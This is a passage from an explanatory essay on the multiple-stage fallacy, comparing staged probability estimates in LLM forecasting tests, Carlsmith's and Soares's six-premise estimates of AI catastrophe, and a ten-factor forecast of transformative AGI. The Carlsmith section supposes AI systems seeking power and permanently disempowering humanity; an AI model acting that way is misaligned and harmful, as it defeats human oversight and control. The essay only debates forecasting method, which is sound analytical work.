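| Break the event into parts | 46.0% | 0.007 worse |
| Make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation in steps) | 45.6% | 0.008 worse |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 0.011 better |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 42.8% | 0.011 better |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 0.030 worse |

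In this table, only the result for Bayesian reasoning was too large to attribute to chance. Breaking the event into parts did not clearly help or hurt, and it did not lower the average forecast. This is weak evidence against the idea that splitting always lowers estimates, because a model can break a question into parts without multiplying probabilities. The models tested were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

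In the table, the instructions that produced lower forecasts also tended to produce better scores, as one would expect if fewer of the events happened than the models predicted. On questions like these, a method that makes every answer too low can look accurate, which may be another reason for caution about niplav's result. A fair test would need many questions on which the staged answer was low and about half of the events happened.

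Forecasters can also split a question into parts without multiplying probabilities. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five smaller questions, and other agents answer them without being shown the main question. The first agent then uses their answers as evidence for its overall forecast. This method still takes the details into account, but a missing route or a badly judged condition distorts the forecast less because the answers are not multiplied together, which would push the forecast down.

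### Kaufman's search for real examples

When Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, his two main examples were Silver's forecast about Trump and Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that two cases were too few to tell whether the method usually helps or hurts, and asked readers for more examples.

Kaufman gave the example of businesses, which often estimate what share of visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who complete each step. If 20 percent of visitors look at a product, 10 percent of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 1 percent of visitors buy it. He said such estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly.

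Readers added only a few more examples of staged estimates. Robin Hanson had made one for cryonics, and a charity evaluator had used stages to predict how informative a planned study would be. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The participant recalled in a Facebook discussion that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time, apparently without anyone thinking it inaccurate.

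These examples can't show how accurate the method is. We won't know whether the cryonics estimates were right for a long time, if ever, and the remark about the tournament included no scores. We do know the outcome of Silver's forecast, but the forecast became well known because it looked so wrong. Even when low estimates are correct, a few of the events will happen, and people will write essays about those few and almost none about the rest.

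A useful sample would have to include every staged forecast from some source, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. It would also have to be large enough to tell whether events that forecasters put at 5 percent happen 5 percent or 15 percent of the time. For that, we would typically need around 40 to 60 independent forecasts before the evidence favoured one answer by 20 to 1.

The website example also differs from most of the disputed ones because its factors are measured conditional probabilities. A business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, then check the multiplied estimate against its actual sales. Astronomers can make similar counts for a few of the Rare Earth conditions, such as how many stars have giant planets, but nobody has counted the planets where microbes gave rise to animals.

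### Carlsmith's six premises

Later forecasters knew about Yudkowsky's criticism and tried to guard against it. One was Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and so ruin its long-term prospects. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

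Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 90% |
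| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises: that people can build such systems, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. He gave these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent.

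Going from the three-premise version to the six-premise version lowered Soares's answer from 77 to 69 percent and left Carlsmith's almost unchanged. Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's multiplies the answer by about 17 in the short version and 13 in the long one. Nearly all of the gap between their answers therefore comes from their different beliefs about AI rather than from the number of premises. In the short version, more than half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith put at 20 percent and Soares at 95.

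Soares's own drop is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. Soares had expected it, and thought he had not raised his later estimates enough even though he knew about the problem. But his figures were quick guesses to the nearest 5 percent, and one person's guesses can't show how large the effect usually is.

Soares argues that the staging affected Carlsmith's inputs, so the two are not entirely separate. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give figures near 50 percent. Six such figures multiply to about 1.6 percent and three to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

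The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six figures is 61 percent. If he had started with three premises and given each 61 percent, he would have reached 23 percent instead of 5 percent. So a habit of giving moderate answers could make a large difference, though not enough to reach Soares's 77 percent. The figures Carlsmith actually gave for three premises were much lower, but they are not an independent check, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and says he had become used to thinking in terms of six premises.

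He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that this only restates the 5 percent, since humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails. He thought a better test would be to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. His examples were at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that handles it competently. If their chances are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Moderate figures thus make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely when it is framed as requiring several conditions.

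Carlsmith replied that the second list works only if survival really needs all three. Humanity might survive with less time to prepare, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He thought some claims really are combinations, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The task is to divide a claim into the parts it really has. If one hidden fact would make several premises true together, the argument should include that fact as a separate premise. In Trump's case, that fact might be that he was a very effective campaigner.

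This advice would improve many staged estimates, including those for planets. For example, a forecaster who treats favourable and unfavourable planetary systems separately does not have to remember to raise every later factor by the right amount.

Carlsmith treated 5 percent as a rough estimate. His answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied with his mood between about 1 and 10 percent. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. He said he would add a percentage point or two for this. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

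His note about the change gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about AI or about the method. One possibility he discussed with Soares was that $1 trillion in damage and the complete loss of human power were more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising the fifth premise alone from 40 to 80 percent would double the product to about 10 percent.

### Ten factors for transformative AI

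*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) went further and multiplied ten factors. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale, which they called "transformative AGI".

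Each entry in the last column of the table is the product of the factors in the rows below it. This is what the overall chance would be if the factor in that row and all those above it were certain.

| Factor | Estimate | Chance left if met so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.7% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 10% |
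| Cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% | 17% |
| A massive increase in chips and electricity | 46% | 38% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 54% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 60% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 86% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 100% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", so they ask whether they have made two of the errors on Yudkowsky's list. They conclude that they have not. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover most routes to transformative AGI. They also adjusted their estimates for the success of earlier steps. For example, they expect the world to build chip factories and power plants much faster if AGI is on the way.

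Some of their adjustments lower the result, because they think governments would be more likely to regulate AI, and rivals more likely to go to war, if AGI seemed close. Trump's early success was a sign of strength that made his later success more likely, whereas early progress toward AGI could provoke resistance. A forecaster who ignored that link might get an answer that was too high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more open to the criticism that they avoid high probabilities. Ten equal factors would each have to be between 79 and 92 percent to reach the judges' range of 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that getting above 10 percent seems to require figures that "feel unreasonably high", but how high a figure feels depends on how finely one divides the question. Their estimates for five possible derailments leave only a 38 percent chance that nothing stops progress. Someone who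 considered derailment as a single risk might well have put that chance higher, as Tversky and Koehler's experiment suggests.

By December 2026, AI systems could work through long software and research tasks on their own, so the 60 percent estimate for algorithms looks too low. These systems still do not meet the contest's definition, which also covers physical work and limits cost. Even if both the algorithms and fast learning were certain, the product would rise only to 1.7 percent. There would still have to be enough robots, chips and power, and progress could still be derailed before 2043.

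The answer therefore depends heavily on the 16 percent for running costs, and would be about six times higher if that factor were certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that matching a human brain takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, though they allow for large errors in both directions. They also expect hardware to become no more than about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. In a 2020 report on the brain, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ calculations per second were more likely than not to be enough. These estimates differ by a factor of 100,000 to a million, which matters more than whether the list has eight factors or ten.

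Neither forecast has resolved, so neither can yet count for or against multiplying stages. If transformative AGI has arrived by 2043, that will favour an estimate of 10 percent over one of 0.4 percent by 25 to 1. If it hasn't, that will favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1, because its arrival by then was unlikely under both forecasts.
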